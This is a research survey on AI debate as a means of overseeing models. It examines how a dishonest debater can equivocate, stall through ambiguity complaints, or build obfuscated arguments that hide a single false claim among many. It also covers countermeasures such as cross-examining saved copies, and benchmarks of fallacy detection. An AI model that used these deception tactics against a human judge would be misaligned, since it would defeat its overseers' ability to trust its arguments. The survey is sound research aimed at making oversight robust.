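The system also lets only the critic complain of ambiguity. Van Laar reasons that a proponent who finds one of the critic's concessions ambiguous can put forward a more precise version and see whether the critic accepts it. This restriction makes sense when one person argues and the other only doubts. In AI debate, both sides make claims, and an objection can be as ambiguous as the node it attacks. "Your passport will not arrive in time" began as an objection to Bali. The simplest change would be to treat whoever wrote a claim as its proponent and let the other debater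 complain about it.

Van Laar's dissertation, *The dialectic of ambiguity* (2003), extends his earlier model so that both sides can correct their own wording without waiting for a complaint. He also used the model to analyse nine exchanges, four from a debate on euthanasia in the Dutch parliament and five from a tobacco lawsuit. The disputed expressions included "unbearable suffering" and "cause". These cases show that the model can describe ambiguities in real arguments, but they do not test whether people argue better when they have to follow its rules.

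### Complaints as a way to stall

A critic with a weak case could keep complaining of ambiguity instead of answering the argument. Van Laar wants requests for clarification to be rare, and several of his rules make them harder to abuse:

- The critic may complain only about a sentence that the proponent has actually used, and has to do so in the next move.
- The critic has to supply the different readings, and cannot simply say that a sentence is unclear.
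- The critic may not complain about wording that the critic proposed. If the proponent accepts "counting 5", the critic cannot then ask what "counting" means.
- Nobody may run the same test twice with the same sentence, readings and context.
- If the readings fail the test, the proponent may repeat the original argument unchanged.

Van Laar's later paper *Ambiguity in argument* again addresses nitpicking and excessive precision. It lets the parties examine whether a complaint or correction was appropriate.

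The rules of Ambiguity Dialectics still leave room for stalling. If an argument contains six sentences with two plausible readings each, the critic can demand six restatements, one after another. Every complaint could pass the test, which requires only that the readings exist, not that the difference between them matters. The proponent can also stall by offering new wording that the critic has to examine and may want to challenge again.

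A critic whose complaint fails loses only the turns spent on it. Turns matter little in an open-ended discussion, but a debater who is ahead in a debate with a fixed number of rounds might gladly use them all on complaints. Designers could require each debater to make all complaints about an argument in one move, and reduce the debater's later character allowance for each complaint that fails. They would also need the judge to reject complaints where the choice of reading makes no difference. The penalties should be small, because an honest critic will sometimes suspect an ambiguity that turns out to be harmless.

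## Cross-examination as a way to fix meanings in advance

By the time a debater answers a complaint of ambiguity, it has usually seen the attack on its claim and can pick the meaning that best survives it. Barnes and colleagues tried to remove this advantage with cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made the claim. The copy has not seen the later debate, so it cannot fit its answer to the attack.

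### The rules

A debater may cross-examine instead of making an argument. The procedure has four steps:

1. The questioner picks an earlier claim, objection or cross-examination answer and writes a question about it, in at most 200 characters.
2. A copy of the debater who wrote that text, restored to the moment just after writing it, answers in at most 200 characters.
3. The questioner may repeat the question a moderate number of times, for example ten, and choose which answer to show. The copies cannot communicate with one another.
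4. The transcript of the round shows the chosen question and answer, and says which debater answered.

The judge sees only what the questioner chooses to quote, so the other attempts don't take up the judge's time. If an answer is vague, the questioner can ask the copy that gave it to clarify.

In the primes debate, the honest debater asks the copy to define "between 5 and 10" using the symbols <, > and =. Asking for symbols is sensible because an answer such as "from 5 to 10" would be no clearer than the original. The copy replies that the phrase means more than 5 and at most 10. That reading makes node B false, so the honest debater attacks that node. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the link instead.

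The honest debater asks its questions before choosing a target, so the copy has to answer without knowing what the target will be.

### Verified quotations

The same rules let debaters label a piece of text and refer back to it. A debater who writes {some text}=(3) can later write "(3)" in place of the passage, or write (3)="some text" to show the judge the original words. The judge can trust that the quotation is exact.

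Labels save space. Barnes and colleagues give the example "(3) implies (4) displaces more water than (5)", which takes about 45 characters however long the three passages are. Labels also prevent drift through paraphrase, since nobody has to restate the claim. However, they fix only the wording. An ambiguous phrase is still ambiguous when a debater quotes it exactly, so debaters also need cross-examination to find out what (3) meant.

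### The iceberg example

One of the physics debates was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over.

An example shows what is wrong with this. A floating object displaces its own weight in water, and air weighs almost nothing. Suppose the ice weighs 90 kilograms, displaces 90 litres, and contains a 20-litre bubble entirely below the waterline. When the air escapes, water fills the hole.

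| Volume below the waterline | Before the air escapes | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ice | 70 litres | 90 litres |
| Air | 20 litres | None |
| Ice and air together | 90 litres | 90 litres |

If "the iceberg's displacement" refers only to the ice, the displacement increases, but the water level stays the same because the extra ice replaces the air. If the phrase refers to the ice and air together, an increase would make a full tub overflow, but the displacement doesn't increase.

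The honest debater could try to explain this switch in the main debate. Barnes and colleagues wrote a sample explanation, which says that the other side first relied on an increase in the total displaced water but now defends only an increase in the displacement due to the ice. It takes up about 220 of the 250 characters allowed. The judge also has to remember what the phrase meant in an earlier round. Such explanations often failed, probably in part because of these difficulties.

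With cross-examination, the honest debater asks a saved copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" in (3) covers the ice and the air or only the ice. There are three cases:

- **The copy usually says "ice only".** The honest debater quotes this and attacks the link, since more ice under the water does not imply more displaced water in total.
- **The copy usually says "ice and air".** The honest debater quotes this and attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, since the air does not sink but escapes. With the numbers above, they could also attack the claim that the displacement increases.
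- **The copy refuses to answer, or says that neither option is right.** The honest debater rephrases the question to meet any reasonable concern. If the copy still refuses, the honest debater quotes the refusal as evidence of evasion.

In the first two cases, the judge only has to compare one short answer with one part of the argument. The third case is harder because the debater may have a good reason to refuse. Barnes and colleagues list several other readings of "the displacement due to the iceberg", including the water displaced by the weight of the ice, which is more than the volume of ice below the waterline. A debater who meant this reading would be right to reject both options.

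### What ten tries reveal

A debater who has not settled on a meaning may give different answers to the same question. Suppose each copy independently says "ice only" with probability 0.8 and "ice and air" with probability 0.2. The probability that ten tries produce both answers is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

The questioner then has a contradiction to show the judge. But honest debaters also make mistakes. If an honest debater's copies give a wrong answer 2% of the time, the probability of at least one slip in ten tries is:

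1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

A dishonest questioner can therefore find a slip almost one time in five, and can try again with a different question. With ten tries at each of five questions, the probability of at least one slip is 0.64. One slip could decide the debate, since the judge rules against anyone caught lying.

The trouble comes from letting the questioner choose which answers to show. A judge who sees one contradictory answer cannot tell whether it is one of several or a rare mistake. Debate designers could require the questioner to report how many copies gave each answer, and ignore a contradiction that appears only once:

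| Contrary answers needed in ten tries | Probability of exposing the 80% debater | Probability of exposing the honest debater who slips 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| At least two | 0.62 | 0.016 |

The stricter rule misses more inconsistent debaters, but it reduces false accusations by a factor of about eleven. It would not help if a common cause, such as a confusing question, led many copies of the honest debater to make the same mistake.

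Commenters on the proposal by Barnes and colleagues noticed a similar danger. One pointed out that a questioner could ask something so obscure and irrelevant that two honest answers would probably differ. Another noted that a program comparing exact words would treat "dog" and "canine" as different answers. A judge should count a contradiction only if it affects whether the argument works.

### Cross-examining people

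Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so the 2019 team used substitutes in its own trials, one of which was backtracking. If an answer surprises the questioner, the debate returns to the point where the term first appeared, and the questioner can make different moves in light of the answer. This requires good faith, because a losing debater could keep sending the debate back.

The team also suggested playing in pairs. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his meaning, Bob's partner, who has seen only the earlier part of the debate, answers the same question Bob did. Alice's partner then tries to guess which answer is whose, and a correct guess wins the debate. A reader objected that a blind guess succeeds half the time, so anyone with less than an even chance of winning should make the accusation. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes a simpler version, in which the partner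 who hasn't seen the later debate answers the question and nobody has to guess. Debaters then have a reason to leave their partners clear notes about what they mean.

They also added a "question-definer", who answers debaters' questions about the wording of the original physics problem without seeing the debate or the solution. Cross-examining a debater would not settle what the problem meant, since neither debater wrote it.

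### From PSPACE to NEXP

Barnes and colleagues claim that cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time. NEXP includes all of PSPACE, and most researchers expect it to be larger, though nobody has proved this.

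Ordinary debate cannot solve problems outside PSPACE because the judge reads a transcript of limited length. A computer could find the winner by working through the possible transcripts one at a time, which takes little more memory than storing a single transcript.

A map puzzle shows why it helps to question separate copies of a debater. Suppose a short program describes a map with 2¹⁰⁰ regions, and a debater claims that the map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match. The colouring would be too long to write out. In a single conversation, a dishonest debater could invent each region's colour when asked, choosing one that fits its earlier answers. Separate copies cannot do this, and unless they all use the same colouring, they will sometimes give the same region different colours. If they do use the same colouring but the claim is false, two neighbours somewhere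 must share a colour, and an opponent with unlimited computing power can find them.

Barnes and colleagues use a case closer to ambiguity. A computation runs for 2ⁿ steps, and its state (everything in its memory at one moment) is too large for the judge to read. The dishonest debater claims a false final state and describes the states at the start, halfway point and end. If the judge could read those states, the debaters could keep splitting whichever half contained an error until one step was left, as they do when counting primes.

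Short descriptions of huge states break this method, because each description fits many states. The honest debater can handle the first split, because only one middle state follows from the true start, and it differs in at least one bit from any state that leads to the false ending. The honest debater can ask for that bit and attack whichever half the answer makes false. After another split, the descriptions of the beginning, middle and end of the disputed stretch may all be vague. Exponentially many readings of the middle may fit some reading of the beginning, and exponentially many may fit some reading of the end, even if none fits both. The honest debater could not then ask enough questions to find the faulty half.

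Cross-examination solves this by letting the honest debater question copies of the dishonest debater saved at the start of the debate. Suppose that, for every bit of every state, these copies give one answer more than half the time. Those answers determine every state in the computation, as if the dishonest debater had written them all down. The honest debater can then follow the splits to a single wrong step, which involves few enough bits for the judge to read. If the dishonest debater changes one of those bits to make the step look right, the honest debater keeps asking the early copies for that bit until one contradicts the change.

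The argument assumes that each debater has unlimited computing power and knows how the other would answer. Barnes and colleagues justify the second assumption by making the debaters copies of the same model. A reader objected that two copies defending opposite answers might spend their effort on different things, so each would know something the other did not. A respondent suggested that the copies could share their internal calculations as well as their trained weights, but admitted that the details were uncertain.

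### Saved copies and commitment stores

A commitment store records only what a debater says, so in a recursive primes debate the second list of primes might never enter it. A debater who answers a challenge can also see the challenge and choose a meaning to suit it. Under cross-examination, a saved copy of the debater has to say what "between" means before anyone decides whether to attack a node or the link. The debater is in effect committed to every answer the copies would give, though most of those answers never appear in writing.

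Barnes and colleagues had already tried formal styles of argument and had asked debaters to commit to claims in advance, but the dishonest debater could often still interpret a claim to suit the current point. A written commitment cannot settle a question about its meaning that nobody thought to ask at the time. Cross-examination lets the opponent put that question to a saved copy of the debater later.

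One reader compared the problem to a guessing game. A player who is supposed to be thinking of a word can change it whenever the guesser gets close, as long as the new word fits all the answers so far. A commitment store containing those answers would look consistent. But if two separate copies of the player were asked to name the word, they would probably name different ones.

A store has advantages over saved copies. Everyone can read it at any time, and it can show that a debater has changed their mind. When Bob learns that the expedited service takes 17 days, a copy saved earlier will still contain his old answer of two weeks. If Alice quotes that copy, Bob will seem to contradict himself, but a store that marks withdrawn claims would show that he openly corrected a mistake. Designers could combine the two by adding each quoted answer to the store, with a note of when the copy was saved.

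A reader of Barnes and Christiano proposed that both debaters first write out their whole arguments, in language the judge can understand, and then quote from each other's. Someone, apparently one of the researchers, replied that this would work and was close to how they expected to run debates in practice. The method is limited to arguments short enough to write out in full.

### Where cross-examination may fail

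Barnes and colleagues concede that some dishonest strategy may defeat the rule, probably by combining evasion with inconsistency. If the honest debater asks whether a claim C is true, a copy of the dishonest debater might reply that C is badly framed. The dishonest debater should then be unable to rely on C, because the honest debater can quote that reply. The danger is that an argument could be specific enough to persuade the judge but too vague for any answer to contradict it.

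Some concepts may also be too large to define this way. One question was enough to separate "ice only" from "ice and air", but an unfamiliar idea in physics might take a page to explain. The team had only a self-described "hand-wavy" argument that cross-examination would work there too: a debater who needs a specific claim later will have to commit to it at the start.

The rule may also make training unstable. A debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent but has to stay consistent with its own saved copies, and the opponent and the saved copies are all copies of the same model. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, in which teammates cannot coordinate secretly and lose if they choose different moves. They suspect that the debate game has no equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies the two sides use, at least one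 side would want to change.

They reported that cross-examination "also seems to help in practice", but gave no success rates with and without it.

### Obfuscated arguments

Even if every claim has one clear meaning, the debaters may not be able to tell which claim is false. Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated when it has so many steps that neither debater knows where the error is, even though both know the conclusion is wrong.

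Barnes and Christiano's simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is not prime but that nobody has factored. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one claim is false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which. Cross-examination reveals nothing, because the dishonest debater means the same thing every time. They doubted that this trick would defeat a debate, since a judge might learn to distrust it, but they thought they could construct less obvious versions for all the physics questions they had been studying.

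They also gave a general logical recipe for defending a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and claims both "A" and "if A then F". Exactly one of these is false. The debater then defends each of them in the same way, using a new statement each time. After ten rounds there are 1,024 small claims, only one of them false. An honest debater who has to guess which branch to follow has one chance in 1,024 of reaching the false claim.

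The judge cannot reject arguments for their length, because honest ones can be just as long. In the honest examples from Barnes and Christiano, some argument trees had about 30 nodes when less than half complete, and judges would often have needed to be at least 99% confident about a single small claim.

The problem also undermines the theoretical result. Barnes and Christiano say that if the debaters have only polynomial computing power, debate can be trusted only for problems in MA, which is thought to be a much smaller class than NEXP. For problems in MA, every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, using random choices and with a small chance of error.

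### What later protocols do about ambiguity

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes cross-examination as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and asking it to commit to whether a proposition is true or false. This is narrower than the 2019 rule and less useful against equivocation, because the opponent could say that "the iceberg's displacement increases" is true without revealing whether it meant to include the air. To find out, the questioner has to ask what the sentence means or ask about a more precise one.

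*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, lets the debaters and the judge question independent copies. In one version, the first debater writes out every step of a computation, the second names a step that is supposedly wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the computation is. This avoids the obfuscation problem in recursive debate, but it requires the first debater to produce the complete argument. Each step is a symbol with one definite value, so ambiguous words do not arise in the proof.

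*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* restores recursion. After Bob assigns a probability to each of Alice's subclaims, she picks one and says whether his probability is too high or too low. She gains if she is right and loses if she is wrong, and the amount depends on the size of his error.

Suppose that exactly one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, her expected gain is:

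0.9 × (1 − 0.9) + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9) = 0

Alice gains nothing by hiding an error where neither she nor Bob can find it. Bob no longer has to locate the error, as long as he is suitably uncertain about where it is. The drawback is that an honest Alice may lose if her argument depends too heavily on small differences in probability.

This proof also assumes that every subclaim has one correct answer, so equivocation could undermine it. Suppose Alice's subclaims are "the iceberg's displacement increases" and "if it increases, the water spills over". Bob takes "the iceberg's displacement" to mean that of the ice only, so he gives the first subclaim a probability of 0.95 and the second 0.05. Alice picks the second, says his probability is too low, and says she meant the ice and air together. If the judge accepts this, she gains 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. If Bob had assumed she meant ice and air, she could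 have picked the first subclaim and said she meant only the ice.

The protocol's last round resembles questioning a saved copy. Alice has to supply the relevant pieces of her underlying proof "with no other debate context", so her answers must all come from one consistent proof. The protocol has no similar check on what her subclaims mean. It also drops the counterarguments that earlier forms of debate allowed. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists restoring counterarguments and adding cross-examination as an open problem, and describes all the current protocols as insufficient in some way.

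Cross-examination also leaves debaters some freedom. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that even when the judge reaches the right verdict, debaters can still choose which true claims to present and how to frame them.

### Experiments with language models

Saved copies should be easy to make with language models, since a program can give a model only the text that existed when it made a claim. Some experiments have used ordinary conversation instead. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, and human judges could ask either one for clarification. A judge could ask what a phrase meant, but the debater had seen the debate so far and could choose a convenient meaning. The experiment compared debate with advice from a single model, so its results do not show whether saved copies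 would have helped.

The instructions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) require debaters to stay consistent with their assigned statement and never abandon it. This fixes the debater's side but not the meaning of its words. In the iceberg example, the dishonest debater defended the same answer throughout while changing the meaning of "the iceberg's displacement".

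*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) treats definitions more directly, making them separate nodes that a challenger can attack as too broad or too narrow during a stage called cross-examination. If a debater had defined "the iceberg's displacement" to include only the ice, the opponent could quote that definition when the debater later included the air as well. But an objection that a definition is too narrow is about which meaning is best, so it doesn't address equivocation between two reasonable meanings.

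## How well people and language models detect equivocation in prose

Without a commitment store or saved copies, a judge has to find shifts in meaning by reading what the debaters wrote. A record of commitments is worth having only if judges do better with it than by reading alone. Researchers have measured parts of the ability to find these shifts by reading, mostly in language models and mostly on single short arguments.

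### Holding on to a correct answer

*Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models abandon a correct answer when someone argues against it with a fallacy. Its benchmark, LoFa, covers ten fallacies, including equivocation, and contains 1,952 factual questions and 19,492 arguments for wrong answers.

Language models wrote the arguments. For each question, a program fetched true facts from Wikipedia and the model DeepSeek-R1 invented false ones. Ten writers, each assigned a different fallacy, used both to write arguments. A checking model rejected any argument that did not fit its assigned fallacy, and the writer tried again. The checker agreed with a panel of five experts more than 95% of the time.

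The test had three steps:

1. The researchers asked a model the question, and continued only if it answered correctly.
2. They stated the false claim without any argument, and continued only if the model did not accept it.
3. They presented up to three fallacious arguments for the claim, and asked the question again after each one.

The score is the percentage of the remaining cases in which the model had not switched to the wrong answer by the end. An uncertain answer counts as resistance. The table shows averages over four sets of questions. A straw man is a distorted version of an opponent's view, and a hasty generalisation is a broad conclusion from too few cases.

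| Model | Equivocation | Straw man | Hasty generalisation | Fallacies it resisted less well than equivocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 44% | 66% | None |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 45% | 79% | None |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 29% | 57% | 85% | None |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56% | 59% | 76% | Appeal to authority |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 78% | 88% | Straw man, appeal to authority |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87% | 85% | 94% | Straw man, appeal to authority |

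The Llama models resisted hasty generalisation better as they grew from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, but their resistance to equivocation barely improved. The 70-billion-parameter model resisted equivocation less well than the smallest one, and on one set of questions it did so only 8% of the time. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 resisted it far better, so equivocation is not the hardest fallacy for every model. Telling GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its resistance to most of the fallacies by 7% to 13%, but the researchers tried this on only one set of questions. They tested the GPT models in mid-2025, and stronger models have appeared since.

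Resisting an argument is different from finding its fault. These models already had the right answer, so they could reject an argument without working out what was wrong with it. They could also detect the ambiguous word and still be persuaded because they accepted an invented fact. A debate judge usually doesn't know the answer and has to rely on the argument.

The sample equivocation that Shen and colleagues print also changes a word's meaning fairly openly. The question is which element is most abundant in the Earth's crust, and the correct answer is oxygen. The writer objects that this oxygen is trapped in rocks and water, then proposes to count an element as "abundant" only if it stands alone. A few lines later, the writer suggests redefining "abundance" as structural necessity. Because these redefinitions are explicit, a model that switches to silicon may have accepted a bad definition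 rather than overlooked a change of meaning.

### Spotting an ambiguity and naming it

In other studies, researchers ask models directly whether an argument is flawed. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Self-Verification Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected ten flawed and ten sound steps of reasoning for each of 232 fallacies. GPT-4 drafted the flawed steps and experts revised them. The experts then wrote the sound steps by changing as few words as possible in the flawed ones, so a model could not do well just by recognising a suspicious topic.

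Fifteen of the fallacies belong to a group called ambiguity. On the 300 steps in that group, GPT-4 judged 83.0% correctly and GPT-3.5 84.3%, where guessing would give 50%. The models did much worse at naming the fallacy: when they saw only the flawed steps and had to choose from all 232 names, GPT-4 was right on 40.0% of those in the ambiguity group and GPT-3.5 on 16.0%.

An accuracy of 83% on single steps would not be enough for a long argument. If a judge has that accuracy on each of ten steps, and mistakes on different steps are independent, the probability of judging all ten correctly is:

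0.83¹⁰ ≈ 0.16

The 83% figure also combines two kinds of error, because a model loses a point whether it misses a flawed step or rejects a sound one.

Explaining the fallacy to the models did not help much. When Hong and colleagues gave GPT-4 the definition of the relevant fallacy before each step, its overall accuracy went from 87.7% to 88.0%. The largest Llama 2 model's accuracy fell from 80.7% to 55.4%. Defining equivocation in a model's instructions will therefore not necessarily make it a better judge of debates.

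Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Good Zero-Shot Fallacy Classifiers?*, asked models to name fallacies without training them on examples. They scored the models from 0 to 100, giving every fallacy equal weight. GPT-4's best scores were 79.87 on a dataset with five fallacies, 50.54 on one with 13 and 52.86 on one with 23. These scores combine all the fallacies in each dataset, so they don't measure how well GPT-4 detects equivocation alone.

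They also compared seven ways of prompting the models. The lowest-ranked one had the models extract the premises and conclusion, then check whether the conclusion followed. The researchers suggest that this made the models focus on whether the argument worked rather than on which fallacy it contained. A debate judge needs to decide whether the argument works, so a low score at naming fallacies may understate how useful a model would be in that role.

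Fallacies can be hard to name because the same flaw can fit more than one label. *MISSCI* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) examined 184 arguments from health misinformation that misrepresent a scientific publication. In one, a study found that the spike protein of the COVID-19 virus inhibits DNA repair, and someone concluded that COVID-19 vaccines do the same. This could be called ambiguity, because "spike protein" covers both the virus's version and the vaccine's, or false equivalence, because the argument assumes that the two versions behave alike. The annotators gave this pair of labels to the same flaw more often than any other pair, and the models also confused this pair most.

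GPT-4 often predicted ambiguity in this study, while Llama 2 never did. Both models were given the claim, the accurate finding behind it and the passage that exposed the flaw. GPT-4's first label was right for 31.7% of flawed steps when it also had to write out the false assumption, and for up to 77.1% when the researchers supplied that assumption. Human evaluators judged that up to 86.7% of the assumptions GPT-4 wrote would fill the gap in the argument, but only about half of these answers also had the right label.

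Newer models also have trouble naming fallacies. Wang, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Follow My Lead*, took one example of each of the 232 fallacies and broke the definitions into yes-or-no questions. Across all the fallacies together, working through the questions raised performance by 20.7% for Claude Sonnet 4, 8.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 3.4% for both GPT-4o and o4-mini. Without the questions, the models often confused two ways of distorting what someone said, stressing particular words and quoting out of context. Every test statement contained a fallacy, so the experiment could not measure how often the models would find a fallacy in a sound argument.

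### Sound arguments that look suspicious

False alarms matter in a debate because an honest debater has to use limited characters to answer them. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) argue in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* that the usual tests make false alarms look rarer than they are, because the sound examples in these tests seldom resemble fallacies. In a sample of 183 sound examples from four benchmarks, annotators found only three that used the same pattern of reasoning as one of the fallacies under study.

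A sound appeal to authority can look almost the same as a fallacious one. Citing a talk-show host on the climate is a fallacy, but citing a climatologist is usually reasonable. Singh and colleagues had one language model write sound arguments that used the patterns of eight fallacies, and had a different model filter them. They then tested a small language model trained to detect those fallacies. It wrongly flagged 16.6% of the sound arguments in its original benchmark and 58.9% of the new ones.

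To check whether the difference arose because the new arguments were harder in general, the researchers also generated sound arguments on the same topics that used the pattern of another fallacy. The detector labelled 85.9% of these as that other fallacy and only 0.4% as the original one. It had learned to recognise an argument's pattern but not whether the argument was sound. Three general-purpose language models that had never trained on the benchmark showed the same tendency.

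This study covered patterns such as appeal to authority, so its error rates may not carry over to equivocation. But an equivocation detector could easily make a similar mistake, such as flagging Alice's ambiguous passport node even when she has evidence that every service is too slow.

Suppose that five of the 100 links in an argument graph depend on an equivocation, and that a detector finds all five. If it also flags 16.6% of the 95 sound links, it raises about 16 false alarms, and roughly a quarter of its warnings are correct. If it flags 58.9% of them, it raises about 56 false alarms, and about one warning in twelve is correct. In either case, the judge would still have to examine every flagged link to find the five that depend on an equivocation.

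### Why a debate is harder

The arguments in these tests are short enough for a reader to see both uses of a term at once, but in a recursive debate the two uses may be several rounds apart.

Readers in these tests also know that they are looking for a fallacy, and many of the tests give them a list of fallacy names to choose from. Wang's test and the health misinformation study contained no sound arguments, so there was always a fallacy to find. By contrast, a judge reading about melting ice is trying to understand the physics and may not be thinking about whether "displacement" has changed its meaning.

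The writers of the test arguments had no reason to hide the fallacy. In LoFa, the checking model discarded arguments in which it could not recognise the assigned fallacy, so the subtlest equivocations were the least likely to be kept. Training a debater to win instead rewards whatever wording the judge fails to catch. High scores on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a judge would catch an equivocation in a debate, while low scores are more worrying.

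A debate judge has one advantage over the readers in these tests, because the opposing debater gains by pointing out the equivocation. How much this helps depends on whether the judge can follow the explanation.

### Comparing statements that are far apart

Finding a contradiction between two distant passages is closer to what a judge has to do. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) tested this on sets of documents like those retrieved for a language model to use in its answer. Most of the models did about as well, or slightly better, when the conflicting documents were far apart. They were generally worst at spotting a document that contradicted itself, and did better when the conflicting statements were important. Most did slightly worse when the conflicting passages were longer.

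This suggests that distance alone may not be a serious obstacle for a model given the whole transcript. But debaters contradict themselves mainly within their own side of the debate, which is more like a document contradicting itself. A small remark about what a phrase covers is also easy to treat as unimportant, even when the whole argument depends on it.

A search for contradictions would also miss an equivocation like Alice's, because her weak and strong claims are compatible. A model would have to compare what she showed with what she later assumed. That is harder than comparing neighbouring turns to see whether the answer got worse. When Becker and colleagues' model did the easier task, only 15% of its warnings were correct on one set of questions.

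There is less evidence about people. The most useful figure comes from Glockner and colleagues, whose three annotators reconstructed the flawed steps in health claims using articles in which fact-checkers had already explained what was wrong. On the 70 arguments that all three completed, each annotator found an average of 72.5% of the flaws in the final combined list. They agreed only moderately on which fallacy they had found, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

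The annotators were looking for every kind of flaw in arguments of a few sentences, so their result does not show how often people notice changed meanings in a long debate. A judge without the fact-checkers' explanations would probably miss more. The capable judges in the 2019 free-text debates remained unreliable after about an hour, but the team did not count how many of the judges' mistakes came from missing a shift in meaning. None of these studies measured how often an unaided person notices that a term's meaning has changed between distant parts of a transcript. A comparison with judges who use a commitment store would need that figure as its baseline.

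### Noticing a shift and judging whether it matters

A judge may fail to notice that a term has changed its meaning, or may notice and draw the wrong conclusion. The second mistake can favour either side. The judge may dismiss a change that ruins the argument as a quibble, or reject a good argument because of a harmless change.

Most of the scores above do not separate missing a shift in meaning from noticing it and accepting the argument anyway. In LoFa, a model that gave in may have missed the new definition of "abundant", or seen it and found it reasonable. A model that Hong and colleagues marked wrong on a flawed step may have missed the ambiguity, or noticed it and thought the conclusion still followed.

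The detector in the work of Singh and colleagues raised false alarms because it recognised the pattern of reasoning correctly but could not tell a good use of it from a bad one. More practice at recognising the pattern would not fix this. To avoid the same problem with equivocation, training would have to include sound arguments with ambiguous words, so that a model learned to check whether one reading of each word works throughout the argument.

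In the iceberg debate, explaining the shift in the meaning of "the iceberg's displacement" did not reliably persuade judges, which suggests that people have trouble with judgement too. Some judges may have forgotten how the other side first used the phrase, and a record of the earlier wording could help them. Others may have understood both meanings but still not known whether the water would spill over under either one.

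## Whether recorded commitments help judges detect shifts

Recent research on AI debate does not appear to include a direct test of whether commitment records help judges detect shifts in meaning. In such a test, researchers would show the same debates to two groups of judges, give only one group a list of each debater's commitments alongside the transcript, and count the shifts each group noticed. The available evidence is indirect and mostly weak, and comes from studies that kept commitment stores for another purpose or changed something else about what judges read.

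### Studies that come close

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) has the most useful design. It compares a language model judge's verdicts on the same debates with and without the rebuttals that follow the opening statements, and counts how many verdicts changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. More text did not always help. Later text from only one side could inform the judge, but it could also support a bad answer or make the judge more inclined to agree. A commitment record is also extra text, so it could likewise help or mislead the judge.

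Most debate experiments score only the verdict. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, human judges' accuracy on claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after advice from a single model. These figures do not measure whether judges detect equivocation, because a judge can miss an equivocation and still reach the right verdict, or notice one and still choose the wrong side.

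Shaheen and colleagues designed a dialogue game for medical experts, with commitment stores and a move for asking what a term means. Their user study found that the game met the experts' needs for collaboration. The experts were trying to agree on a recommendation, so none of them had a reason to hide a change in meaning.

### PERSUASIO

Robinson and colleagues kept commitment stores in a much larger experiment, but not for judges to read. They built PERSUASIO, a platform where people and language models debate under Prakken's rules while a language model updates each debater's store.

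The study included 192 debates on one topic, the trade-offs of government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. Each debater took a left-leaning or right-leaning position. The first opened with a one-sentence claim, and the second argued against it. The 22 debaters were 13 computer science undergraduates and nine model configurations. GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium were each set up as a single model, as a team of specialised agents, and as a team that could also look up example arguments. Of the debates, 144 were between models, 36 were between a model and a human, and 12 were between humans.

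The researchers then ranked the debaters in two ways. In the formal ranking, a debater won by getting the opponent to withdraw their opening claim or concede the debater's own. If neither happened within 40 turns, or within 30 minutes when a human took part, the debate was a draw. For the persuasiveness ranking, 3,234 crowdworkers compared pairs of excerpts and made 9,702 judgements about which speaker was more persuasive.

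| | Persuasiveness ranking | Formal ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Places of the nine model configurations | 1–9 | 2–5, 8, 11–14 |
| Places of the 13 humans | 10–22 | 1, 6, 7, 9, 10, 15–22 |
| Average place, models | 5 | 8 |
| Average place, humans | 16 | 14 |

Every model configuration beat every human on persuasiveness, but the formal ranking put a human first who had come fifteenth for persuasiveness. GPT-4o with the full set of agents and examples fell from first place for persuasiveness to thirteenth in the formal ranking. The agreement between the two rankings was 0.41, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

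Robinson and colleagues write that humans took six of the top ten places under the formal rules, but their table lists five. Humans also took the bottom eight places. So some students did well under these rules, but the models did better on average. The students' inexperience may explain part of the models' lead in persuasiveness. In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 405B won only 51.2% of its debates against 20 experienced human debaters, and ranked sixth of 21.

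The gap between the rankings gives some reason to want a judge who relies on more than an overall impression. It does not show that a commitment store would improve the judge's verdict, for several reasons:

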